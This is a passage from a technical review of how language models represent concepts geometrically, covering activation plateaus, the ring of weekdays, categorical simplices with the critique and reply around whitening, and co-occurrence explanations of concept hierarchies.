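One source of such evidence is the activation plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) described in *Interim research report*. They moved activations in GPT-2 small in random directions. When the activation came from real text, the output barely changed until they had turned it by about 40 degrees, but when they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately. Real activations therefore seem to sit in regions where small changes have little effect on the output. This is why Gupta and colleagues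 treat low sensitivity as a sign that an activation resembles those that ordinary inputs produce.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, studied pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. Moving from one text's activation to the other's in GPT-2 Large often had little effect at first, then a sudden large effect, then little again. These plateaus were flatter, and the boundary between them sharper, when more layers separated the intervention from the measurement, which fits the difference between steering in layers 2 and 28. Holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant did not. Some pairs of texts showed no plateau at all. Training evidently creates the effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found no such regions in untrained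 models, and found sharper boundaries in larger models and later in training.

The leading explanation is error correction. A network that computes in superposition has to suppress the slight interference between features before it accumulates, and a small random perturbation looks much like that interference. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested a consequence of this idea in six models. Error correction should make a model more sensitive to a perturbation along one feature's direction than to an equally large one that mixes two features. They modelled the edge of the plateau as

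x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ = 1,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two parts of the perturbation, each as a fraction of what it would take to leave the plateau in that direction alone. If p is 2, mixtures are no different from single directions. They found p of about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for directions that represent concepts such as gender or wealth. An even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts then has to go about 5 per cent further than either alone, so the effect is consistent but small.

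Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that real activations would keep their plateaus after adding or removing a few SAE features. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations built from SAE features lack the plateaus that real ones have. Either the explanation is incomplete, or the SAE features differ from those the model uses.

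### A map of sensitivity

To map the plateaus around the ring, Gupta and colleagues calculated the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each coordinate in layer 28 changes with each coordinate in layer 2. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, combines the sensitivity in all directions into one number. They evaluated this norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre, from zero to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The map for Llama has seven minima, one at each day. Low-sensitivity regions extend inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel.

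The table shows how many times more sensitive each model is between the days than at them, for points on the ring.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the days | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

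The first row is much higher than the others because a single direction has little weight in the norm. With 100 equally sensitive directions, tripling the sensitivity of one raises the norm by only 4 per cent. The high values along the ring and the staircase both reflect the switch from one day to the next. The other rows are better evidence that the arcs are unusual places, because they show that Llama and Mistral are also moderately more sensitive there to changes unrelated to the choice of day. GPT-2 XL shows no such increase.

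Gupta and colleagues tested whether the pattern might arise only because the vocabulary has seven separate day names. They removed the 14 tokens for the days (each name with and without a leading space) from the output distribution. The signal became much weaker, but the seven peaks remained. The peaks also appeared in random sets of 14 tokens. The logit of each day's name changed fastest near its own day, but the tokens with the clearest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to days. Their unembedding vectors were no closer to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors were. The day names therefore strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

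### Time of day

If the arcs represent time of day, texts that mention a time should produce activations on them. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday." with 22 different clock times. In the activations at the day's name, the first principal component tracked the time, while the ring of days lay in the second and third. The main direction for clock time was 88 degrees from the plane of the ring, and 99.8 per cent of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

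The small remainder did shift activations in the direction Engels and colleagues reported, towards the previous day for early times and the next day for late ones. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, and neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the average for Monday represents midday and time runs evenly around the ring, midnight should be about 26 degrees away, four times the largest shift. Phrases such as "very rainy" or "notably dusty" moved activations by similar amounts, so the shift may have little to do with time.

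A steering experiment tested whether the model uses this shift. After a text such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the next-token probabilities give an average predicted hour. Moving the activation for "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Gupta and colleagues then took the average difference between late and early times, removed the part that runs along the ring, and applied the remainder with the same strength. This moved the predicted time 1.1 hours later in one direction and 1.8 hours earlier in the other. Llama's representation of the time of day at that token therefore affects its predictions, but it lies along a direction that leaves the ring.

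### What a mixture of two days would look like

The arcs could instead represent uncertainty about the day. The simplest version of this idea is a weighted average, which small transformers trained on artificial data do use for uncertain states. If a text gives Monday a probability of p and Wednesday the rest, the activation would be

p·c_Mon + (1 − p)·c_Wed.

As p changes, this point moves along the chord, the straight line between the two days, and so passes inside the ring. It does not matter that the averages span more than two dimensions, because projecting onto a plane turns a weighted average into the same weighted average of the projected points. On a regular circle, the midpoint of the chord between days k steps apart lies at cos(πk/7) of the radius:

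| Days apart | Example | Distance of the midpoint from the centre | Direction of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, Tuesday | 0.90 | Halfway between the two |
| 2 | Monday, Wednesday | 0.62 | Tuesday |
| 3 | Monday, Thursday | 0.22 | Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday |

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording ranged from "always" for one day and "never" for the other, through "sometimes" for both, to the reverse. They recorded the layer 28 activation at the full stop. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre along one day's spoke. When the sentence began to favour the other day, 76 to 95 per cent of activations lay along that day's spoke, and they moved outwards as the stated confidence increased.

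For days two steps apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, whereas a mixture would have brought it down to 0.35. Across the three separations, the distance fell by 21 to 27 per cent, whereas mixtures would have reduced it by 10, 38 and 78 per cent. The direction of the activations is stronger evidence against a mixture. A mixture of Monday and Wednesday should point towards Tuesday, a whole day away from either, but the activations stayed about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke whether the sentence was certain or evenly split. They formed two groups in line with the two days the sentence named, and averaging the groups together would have produced a point between the days, where few activations lie.

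Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave similar results. For neighbouring days, however, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. In GPT-2's circles, distance from the centre measures how strongly the feature is active, so a point closer to the centre may just mean a weaker "Monday". The experiment covers only one plane at one token, and the model may represent the probabilities of the two days elsewhere.

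### Days in ordinary text

The arcs might represent something other than time or uncertainty, so Gupta and colleagues searched more broadly. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring in layer 28 of Llama and analysed the rest. At first the arcs seemed to contain activations, because those for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

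Most of this scatter came from the context. Suppose the preceding text adds the same vector t to the activation for every day, so that the activation for day d is c_d + t. Averaging the activations for all seven day names in the same text gives c̄ + t, where c̄ is the centre of the ring. Subtracting that average from the activation for day d removes t and leaves c_d − c̄. If the text instead rotated the days around the ring, the subtraction would not remove the rotation.

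When Gupta and colleagues did this, the scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. The midpoint between neighbouring days is about 0.45 radii from each, so a typical activation lies only halfway from its day's centre to that midpoint. Context moves the whole ring far more than it moves a day around the ring. The excerpts end at the day's name, so the search would miss any movement that depends on later words, such as "evening" in "Monday evening".

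### Limits, and concepts that vary continuously

The experiments support seven states arranged in a circle more than a continuous ring, and the time-of-day and web-text results are the strongest evidence for this. However, the experiments cover only one concept and compare three models only on sensitivity. Gupta and colleagues also used the spline from Wurgaft and colleagues rather than choosing the path best suited to their question, so some other route between neighbouring days might stay in regions of low sensitivity. The spokes make this less likely, since sensitivity also rises between the days inside and outside the ring, but the map covers only one surface in a space of thousands of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues say it is unclear what causes plateaus and how reliably low sensitivity identifies ordinary activations.

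The week may also be unusually easy to represent as separate states, because it has only seven values, each with a one-token name. Modell and colleagues distinguish features with a discrete set of values from continuous ones such as colour, which can vary in hue, saturation and lightness. A model that receives images encounters many hues between those that have common names, so its activations for hue might fill a whole curve, while those for the days leave most of theirs empty. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, found that three such models represent similar hues by similar vectors. They also found that hues within one named category lie closer together than their physical differences would suggest, so colour names still affect how these models represent hue.

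In models trained only on text, colours may be more like the days. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the activations for colour descriptions, such as "dark green", with a colour space based on human perception. The scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2, where 1 means identical patterns of similarity. They peaked in the early to middle layers and fell sharply towards the output. A smooth arrangement of colour names in such a model could therefore reflect how people use the words, and the arc between any two names would need the same tests as the arc from Monday to Tuesday.

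## Categories as simplices and polytopes

Most categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, have no natural order, unlike the days of the week. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed a geometry for such categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Each category has a vector, and the vectors for a set of alternatives are the corners of a polytope. Nesting one category in another, as mammal is nested in animal, produces a right angle. The theory covers only the last step of the model, where the final activation is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. Critics argue that much the same geometry would appear without any learned structure.

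### Choosing the angles

Park and colleagues define a concept as a variable that the text influences and that in turn influences the next token. Some concepts correspond to pairs of words. For example, changing male to female turns "man" into "woman" and "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if each can be set regardless of the other's value. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. "Dog or cat" and "animal or plant" are not separable, because a plant can't be a dog or a cat.

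The theory requires separable concepts to be perpendicular, but we cannot tell from the model's output whether they are. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and apply the opposite change to the final activation, all logits stay the same, but the angles between vectors can change. For example, doubling the first coordinate of the unembedding vectors and halving that of the activation leaves the output unchanged but turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. Park and colleagues choose an equivalent coordinate system in which separable concepts are perpendicular. The ordinary dot product in that system is the causal inner product.

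They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u_y − ū),

where ū is the average unembedding vector and Cov(u) is the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. Subtracting ū lowers all logits by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the probabilities either. The whitened vectors vary equally in every direction. The dot product of two directions of length 1 then equals the correlation, across the vocabulary, between the tokens' positions along them. Whitening therefore makes separable concepts perpendicular only to the extent that they are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

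### From a direction to a vector

In whitened coordinates, adding a vector for "animal" to the activation should make animal words more likely without affecting other choices, including which animal word is chosen. If the vector also favoured "dog" over "cat", it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

Park and colleagues assign each category w a set of tokens Y(w), and call z subordinate to w if Y(z) lies inside Y(w). They say a vector represents w if adding any positive multiple of it raises the probability of w but does not change the probability of any concept subordinate to w or separable from it.

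This requirement determines the dot products. Adding the vector changes the odds of "dog" against "cat" unless it has the same dot product with both words, so it must have the same dot product with every animal word. It also has one common dot product with all the words outside the category, such as "car" and "flower". If we choose the origin so that the outside value is zero, the direction d_w of length 1 satisfies

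d_w·g(y) = b_w if y is in Y(w), and 0 otherwise,

for some positive number b_w. Park and colleagues use this number as the length of the category's vector, ℓ_w = b_w d_w. Lengths make addition and subtraction meaningful, so that ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal represents the contrast between birds and mammals. They also provide a convenient scale. The score g(y)·ℓ_w/‖ℓ_w‖² should be 1 for every member of the category and 0 for every other word. Park and colleagues do not expect training to produce this exactly, only that the members scatter narrowly around 1 and the other words around 0.

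### Corners and right angles

The polytope for a set of alternatives is the convex hull of their vectors. Any set of words has one, even an unrelated set such as {dog, sandwich, running}. Park and colleagues therefore also require that the model be able to produce every probability distribution over the alternatives, which makes the polytope a simplex. If three vectors lie on one line, moving along it cannot raise the third alternative's probability without changing the ratio between the first two. If they form a triangle, moving towards the third corner at right angles to the opposite side raises that probability and keeps the ratio fixed. Seven days of the week arranged in a flat heptagon fail the condition, because setting seven probabilities takes six free numbers and a plane provides only two.

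The theory places words at the corners of these polytopes and gives the interior no meaning, whereas the interior points of a probability simplex represent uncertainty.

For nested categories, Park and colleagues proved that if z is subordinate to w, then

ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) = 0.

Adding the vector ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal changes the odds of mammals against other animals. Adding ℓ_animal must not change those odds, so the two vectors are perpendicular. ℓ_mammal is the sum of the two, so it is longer than ℓ_animal and points partly in the same direction.

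It also follows that the animal vector and the difference between animals and plants are both perpendicular to the difference between birds and mammals. Successive steps down a chain of categories are perpendicular too, such as the step from "animal" to "mammal" and the step from "mammal" to "dog". The triangle of mammals, birds and fish therefore lies in a plane perpendicular to the animal vector, and the next level down adds further polytopes perpendicular to that plane.

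### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges the meanings of English words from general to specific. The set Y(w) contains every word below w in the hierarchy, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They also tested the noun categories on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got largely the same results.

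The simplest estimate of a category's vector is the average of its members' whitened vectors, but the members' scores then scatter widely. Park and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the members lie close together and far from other words. Write g_w for the whitened vector of a random member. The direction is

Cov(g_w)† E(g_w),

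scaled to length 1, where E(g_w) is the members' average and † marks a pseudo-inverse, which plays the part of an inverse when a matrix has none. Multiplying by it reduces the weight of directions in which the members differ from one another. The length of the category's vector is the position of the members' average along this direction. Because a category has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, they used a standard correction to stabilise the covariance estimate.

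In the main test, Park and colleagues fitted each vector to 70 per cent of a category's words and scored the held-out 30 per cent. For most categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average, while random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

They then measured the cosine between ℓ_parent and ℓ_child − ℓ_parent, which the theory predicts to be 0. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random category. But it also stayed close to 0 when they shuffled the unembeddings, which made each category a random collection of words. They therefore fitted each category to a separate random 70 per cent of its words, so that the parent's words no longer included all of the child's. The original vectors still gave cosines close to 0, while the shuffled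 ones gave about −0.2.

In a third set of results, on steering, adding a vector of length 1 that points from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words against plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the log odds of reptiles against mammals by only −0.06. The corresponding figures were 14.42 for scientists against contestants and −0.15 for athletes against players. Each shift equals a dot product between fixed vectors, whatever the text is, so these figures only describe the unembedding vectors in another way, although they resemble the results of an intervention on the model.

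Individual word pairs also shifted much more than the small averages suggest. For reptiles and mammals, the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.22, or a factor of 3.4 in the odds. After whitening, any vector of length 1 shifts the log odds of random token pairs by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.41. The animal vector therefore shifts the odds between a reptile and a mammal about as much as an arbitrary vector of the same length would.

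### The same shapes in nonsense

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and polytopes are trivial in a space with so many dimensions. They applied the code of Park and colleagues to material that should not show the pattern:

- Emotions: six categories such as joy ("mirth", "bliss") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). Words for joy lay around zero on the sadness axis, although one might expect opposites to lie on opposite sides.
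- Nonsense: five categories of roughly 100 unrelated words each. One began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories formed simplices and right angles too.
- Untrained vectors: the animal categories again, but with random unembedding vectors. The same shapes appeared.

They attribute the right angles to whitening. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than dimensions, whitening could make every pair of token vectors perpendicular, apart from a small correction for subtracting the average. Gemma has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.022 for Gemma. Almost all pairs are therefore nearly perpendicular, and the theory's right angles hold approximately for any made-up hierarchy.

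Their argument about polytopes is that a convex hull takes up very little of the space. A few category vectors span a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, so their hull has zero volume and another random vector has no chance of falling inside it. Even when there are more categories than dimensions, a random vector is unlikely to fall inside the hull unless the number of categories is exponential in the dimension. A few random vectors also nearly always form a simplex, so finding one is not evidence of a natural category.

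The emotion result does not count for or against the theory, because words for joy should score around zero on the sadness axis whether the theory is right or the scores are due to chance. The theory predicts a score of 0 for every word outside a category, whether its meaning is unrelated or opposite.

### Bleggs and lants

Golechha and colleagues illustrate their argument with six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the others "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". None of these categories means anything. Let the vector of each category be the average of its tokens, which the estimator of Park and colleagues resembles:

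blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and lant = a.

The dot product of "blegg" with "lant" is 1/3, and its dot product with itself is 3/9, also 1/3. Therefore

blegg·(lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0,

and the right angle between parent and child holds exactly. Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c. With the sum, the product is 1 − 3 = −2 and the right angle disappears, so the example needs the average.

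It works because a, b and c all have the same dot product with their average, the parent. The average of any subset also has that dot product with the parent, so the difference between the subset's average and the parent is orthogonal to the parent. Park and colleagues give essentially this derivation for random vectors in an appendix, to explain why their shuffled unembeddings passed whenever the parent's words included all of the child's.

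The test with random parents does not rule out this explanation. If the random parent r is perpendicular to the child z and has the same length, then r·(z − r) = −‖r‖², and the cosine between r and z − r is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The cosine is far from zero because r appears in both vectors, with a minus sign in the second. Two unrelated vectors would give the same result even in a space that encodes no meaning. In the example, treating "rube" as the parent of "lant" gives a cosine of −0.5, which is closer to zero because "rube" is the shorter vector.

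Testing on held-out words is more informative. If we fit "blegg" to a and b only, the vector is (a + b)/2. Both words score 1, but c scores 0, because we can't predict the third member of an invented category from the other two. If all the bleggs also have a component of length 2 along a seventh axis, which the rubes lack, the vector fitted to a and b contains that component, and c scores 4/4.5, or 0.89. The held-out test detects whether the members share a component, but the right angle between nested categories appears whether or not they do.

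This also explains the result with separate samples. Suppose a shuffled category has tokens that are all perpendicular, and each vector is an average over an independent 70 per cent sample. The expected cosine is then about −0.24 if the child contains half of the parent's words, and −0.16 if it contains a quarter. These values are close to the −0.2 that Park and colleagues found. The cosine is negative because the parent's vector has a positive dot product with the words in its own sample and a zero dot product with the child's words that the sample missed.

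For the original unembeddings the cosine stayed near zero, so the missed words must score about as high as the sampled ones, because ℓ_w·(ℓ_z − ℓ_w) is zero exactly when the child's vector scores 1 on the parent's scale. The test with separate samples is therefore another version of the held-out test. It supports the claim that real categories have a common component, which implies that ℓ_w and ℓ_z − ℓ_w are orthogonal.

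Park and colleagues found separate evidence in sibling categories. Categories with the same parent, such as mammals and birds, have similar vectors, and shuffling removes this similarity. They present the similarity as a consequence of the theory, since both vectors contain ℓ_animal. But the vectors for "lant" and "nant" are perpendicular even though both contain the blegg vector, because their remaining parts point away from each other. A shared parent therefore doesn't guarantee similarity, so the similarity between siblings in Gemma reflects something the model learned. Some of it may simply reflect which words tend to occur together.

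The steering figures are harder to interpret because Park and colleagues measured the shift on the same words they used to fit the vectors. Whitened token vectors in Gemma have a typical length of √2048, or about 45. If we average 50 unrelated tokens for each of two invented categories, the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, shifts the log odds between their own tokens by about 9. With 500 tokens in each category, the shift is 2.9. A shift of 5.13 between plants and animals therefore means little without the category sizes and a comparison with shuffled categories.

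The word lists include plurals and capitalised forms, which weakens the held-out test because a held-out "dogs" may have "dog" or "Dog" among the training words. Shuffling separates these forms, so it does not control for the overlap. A stricter test would keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split and compare real categories with random sets of nouns instead of shuffled vectors.

### The reply

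The exchange began when Park, the original paper's first author, replied in a comment to an earlier version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Park agreed that the first version of the original paper had too few baselines. The second version added the random parents, the shuffled unembeddings and the separate samples.

Park pointed out that the critics had plotted words against "sadness" and "all emotions" without estimating a vector for joy. With their word lists, the cosine between the vectors for sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. The critics had called this last pair perpendicular in a caption in their post. The 0.68 refutes the caption but is little evidence of anything else, because the same cosine would be 0.71 if the vectors for sadness and joy were unrelated and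 equal in length.

According to the critics, the original team also argued by email that some texts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two need not be opposites. The critics still worried about steering, because subtracting a joy vector that has no effect on sadness would not produce sadness. But the theory does offer a vector for that purpose, ℓ_sadness − ℓ_joy, which makes words for sadness more likely and words for joy less likely.

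Park's defence of the simplices was more limited. Park saw the contribution as giving category vectors a length, from which polytopes follow. The theory predicts that words gather at the corners, but in practice they are "slightly dispersed" around them, so the tightness of the clusters is a better measure than the existence of a simplex.

The corners' distance from the centre may also help distinguish real categories from random ones. One reader of the post repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. This is expected, because the average of N unrelated whitened vectors has a length of about √(2048/N), which shrinks as the category grows, while a component that all members share does not shrink. The critics' nonsense lists are a less suitable baseline than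 random tokens, since "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus" are all English nouns for concrete things and probably share a component.

### What whitening contributes

Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappear if they centre the unembedding vectors but do not whiten them. They take this to show that the causal inner product reveals the correct geometry. Critics can reply that whitening pushes vectors towards right angles regardless of what the vectors represent.

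Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, used a control that could help separate these readings. To carry a concept's direction from one language to another, they rotated the activations of the first language to match those of the second. If the causal inner product captures meaning, whitening both sets of activations first should improve the match. For the control, they built covariance matrices with the true eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, so that whitening stretched the space by the same amounts but in arbitrary directions.

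Across 17 models and four language pairs, true whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3 per cent of cases and false whitening in 51.0 per cent. The average gain in cosine similarity was about 0.001 for both, so the particular directions that whitening stretches made no measurable difference. This experiment tested a different use of the causal inner product, so it doesn't overturn the WordNet results, but the same control would be useful for them too.

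Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the theory better. The concept directions they estimated from activations lay mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little, whereas differences between unembedding vectors lay mostly where those vectors vary a lot. We would expect this contrast from the causal inner product. In the original coordinates, the direction to add to an activation is the concept's unembedding direction multiplied by the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix, which enlarges the components along directions with little variance.

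### Triangles and tetrahedra of languages

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reported more simplices in *When Language Representations Interact*. They applied the method to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance languages (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In plots of the whitened vectors, three languages from one family formed a triangle and four formed a tetrahedron. The shape was roughly perpendicular to the vector for the family. The researchers took this as a sign that the models encode languages hierarchically.

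The objection from high dimension applies fully to these shapes. We would expect any four lists of tokens to form a tetrahedron. A language family whose word list combines those of its languages would be roughly perpendicular to the tetrahedron, just as "blegg" is perpendicular to the differences between its members. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in many dimensions can alone produce near-perpendicular directions, but they do not compare the tetrahedra with shuffled or invented groups.

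Their evidence for the individual languages is stronger. For each of 28 pairs of languages, they averaged the differences between translated words, then checked each word pair against a direction estimated without it. Invented categories would fail this test. Most pairs lay clearly further along that direction than random pairs of words did. The result for Dutch and Swedish was weaker, though still better than chance. Adding the directions to the final activation also shifted the log odds towards the target language, but had only a limited effect on the models' generated text.

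The objection also doesn't explain the unequal distances between languages. Four unrelated word lists of similar size should form a nearly regular tetrahedron, but Marinov and colleagues found similar languages closer together. The edge lengths therefore carry information beyond the existence of the tetrahedron, although some of it may concern spelling. German capitalises all its nouns, and the directions for German overlapped with those for capital letters. Short words such as the French "bas" and "est" also occur as fragments of unrelated words, so their unembedding vectors aren't specific to French.

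## Hierarchies of categories and word co-occurrence

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* showed that invented categories produce right angles too, but the component that members of a real category share still needs an explanation. Park and colleagues explain the geometry by its function, which is to let the model switch from "bird" to "fish" without changing "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) instead traces the geometry to which words appear near each other in text, much as Karkada and colleagues did for the circle of months.

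### Co-occurrence on a tree of seven words

Nava and Wyart start from the same normalised co-occurrence matrix M, whose entry for two words is positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts. They measure the distance between two words in WordNet by counting the steps up and down the hierarchy. In English Wikipedia, the average entry falls roughly exponentially with this distance d:

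f(d) ≈ 1.967 e^(−1.235d).

Each step multiplies the entry by 0.29. On this curve, words one step apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as they would by chance, and words two steps apart about 1.2 times as often. The theory assumes that the entry depends only on distance, so it does not model the variation around these averages.

For example, suppose "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the entry for two words halves with each step between them, from 1 for a word with itself to 1/16 for "flower" and "bird", which are four steps apart.

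The vector that is +1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 for the other words is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 0.75. Multiplying it by M gives each word its entry with "flower" minus its entry with "tree". This is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for "flower" and −0.75 for "tree". It is 0 for every other word, because each is equally far from both. By the same argument, the vector that contrasts "bird" with "fish" is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.75.

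Now let the three plant words be +1 and the three animal words −1. "Organism" again gets 0. "Plant" gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 from its own branch and loses 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 to the other, leaving 1.5. "Flower" gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and loses 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/16, also leaving 1.5. This split has twice the eigenvalue of the finer ones because each side has more words with the same sign, and their contributions add up.

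| Eigenvalue | Organism | Plant | Animal | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The first eigenvector separates only the levels of the tree. The table omits three eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of 0.66, 0.38 and 0.32, which contrast general words with more specific ones. If the axes are scaled as for the four seasons, the plant words lie at 0.5 on the second axis and the animal words at −0.5. On the third axis, "flower" lies at 0.61 and "tree" at −0.61. The third and fourth eigenvalues are equal, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. One such mixture contrasts "flower" and "bird" with "tree" and "fish".

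Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for balanced trees of any depth, with any fixed number of branches at each node, if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance. Swapping the branches below a node doesn't change any distances, so the matrix breaks into separate blocks, one for each node that branches and one for the levels. The block for a high node contains the block for a lower node as its upper-left corner, and enlarging a symmetric matrix in this way can't reduce its largest eigenvalue. The leading eigenvectors therefore split the tree from coarse to fine. The order holds only approximately for irregular trees.

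An older theory of how children acquire concepts has the same order of splits. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a simple network that learns to list the properties of items such as a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network learns the distinction between animals and plants first, because that distinction explains more of the data than finer ones do and the time needed to learn a distinction is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. Their network learned from explicit properties such as "can move", whereas Nava and Wyart need only word co-occurrence.

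### Tests on word embeddings and Gemma

Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words, gave every remaining word a single parent and sampled balanced trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. They compared the eigenvectors that the exponential formula predicts with those of the actual word vectors. As equal eigenvalues leave the individual eigenvectors undetermined, they compared the spaces that the first k of them span:

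g(k) = (1/k)‖U_kᵀV_k‖²,

where the columns of U_k are the measured eigenvectors and those of V_k the predicted ones. This is the average share of a predicted eigenvector that lies within the measured space. It is 1 for a perfect match and k/15 on average for a random space.

They used two baselines, one that shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary and a stricter one that shuffled them only among the 15 words of each tree. Word2vec-style embeddings, computed directly from M, matched the prediction clearly better than either baseline. Because the prediction comes from averages of the same matrix, this result mainly confirms that real word statistics are close to the idealised tree. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B are a more independent test, and they also beat both baselines. They did so even without whitening, so whitening cannot explain the match, though it may explain the right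 angles that Park and colleagues found. Activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, recorded on single words without context, matched the prediction much less well but still better than the baselines.

Nava and Wyart then built word vectors from the exponential formula alone, without a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' category estimator with separate samples for parent and child. The parent's vector was again nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child's and parent's vectors, and this pattern disappeared when they replaced the parents with random categories. Words from a category that were held out of the estimate also scored higher on the category's vector than random words did.

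The seven-word tree shows why a held-out word can do this. If the vector for the animals is the average of "animal" and "fish" only, scaled so that those two words score 1 on average, then "bird" scores 0.5 and "flower" 0.125. In a made-up category of unrelated words, the held-out member would score 0. Co-occurrence therefore produces the shared component that distinguished Gemma's real categories from invented ones, so finding that component is no longer evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

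### Closeness without direction

Co-occurrence is symmetric, since "bird" occurs near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" occurs near "bird". Inclusion is not, because every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird. A geometry that reflects only distance in the tree doesn't show which of two concepts includes the other. The first eigenvector in the example does give more general words higher values, but only because they are closer to the centre of the tree.

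Mathematics is a good place to look for the missing direction, because definitions settle which concept includes which. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested 97 mathematical structures, such as groups, rings and metric spaces, in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each structure, with instructions not to name it. The concept vector v_c is the average activation at the last token of the texts about c, minus the average over all concepts. Gangloff measured how strongly the texts about one concept express another with the ratio

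r(c → c′) = v_c·v_c′ / N_c′,

where N_c′ is the average score of the texts about c′ on their own vector. If texts about rings scored as high on "group" as texts about groups do, the ratio would be 1.

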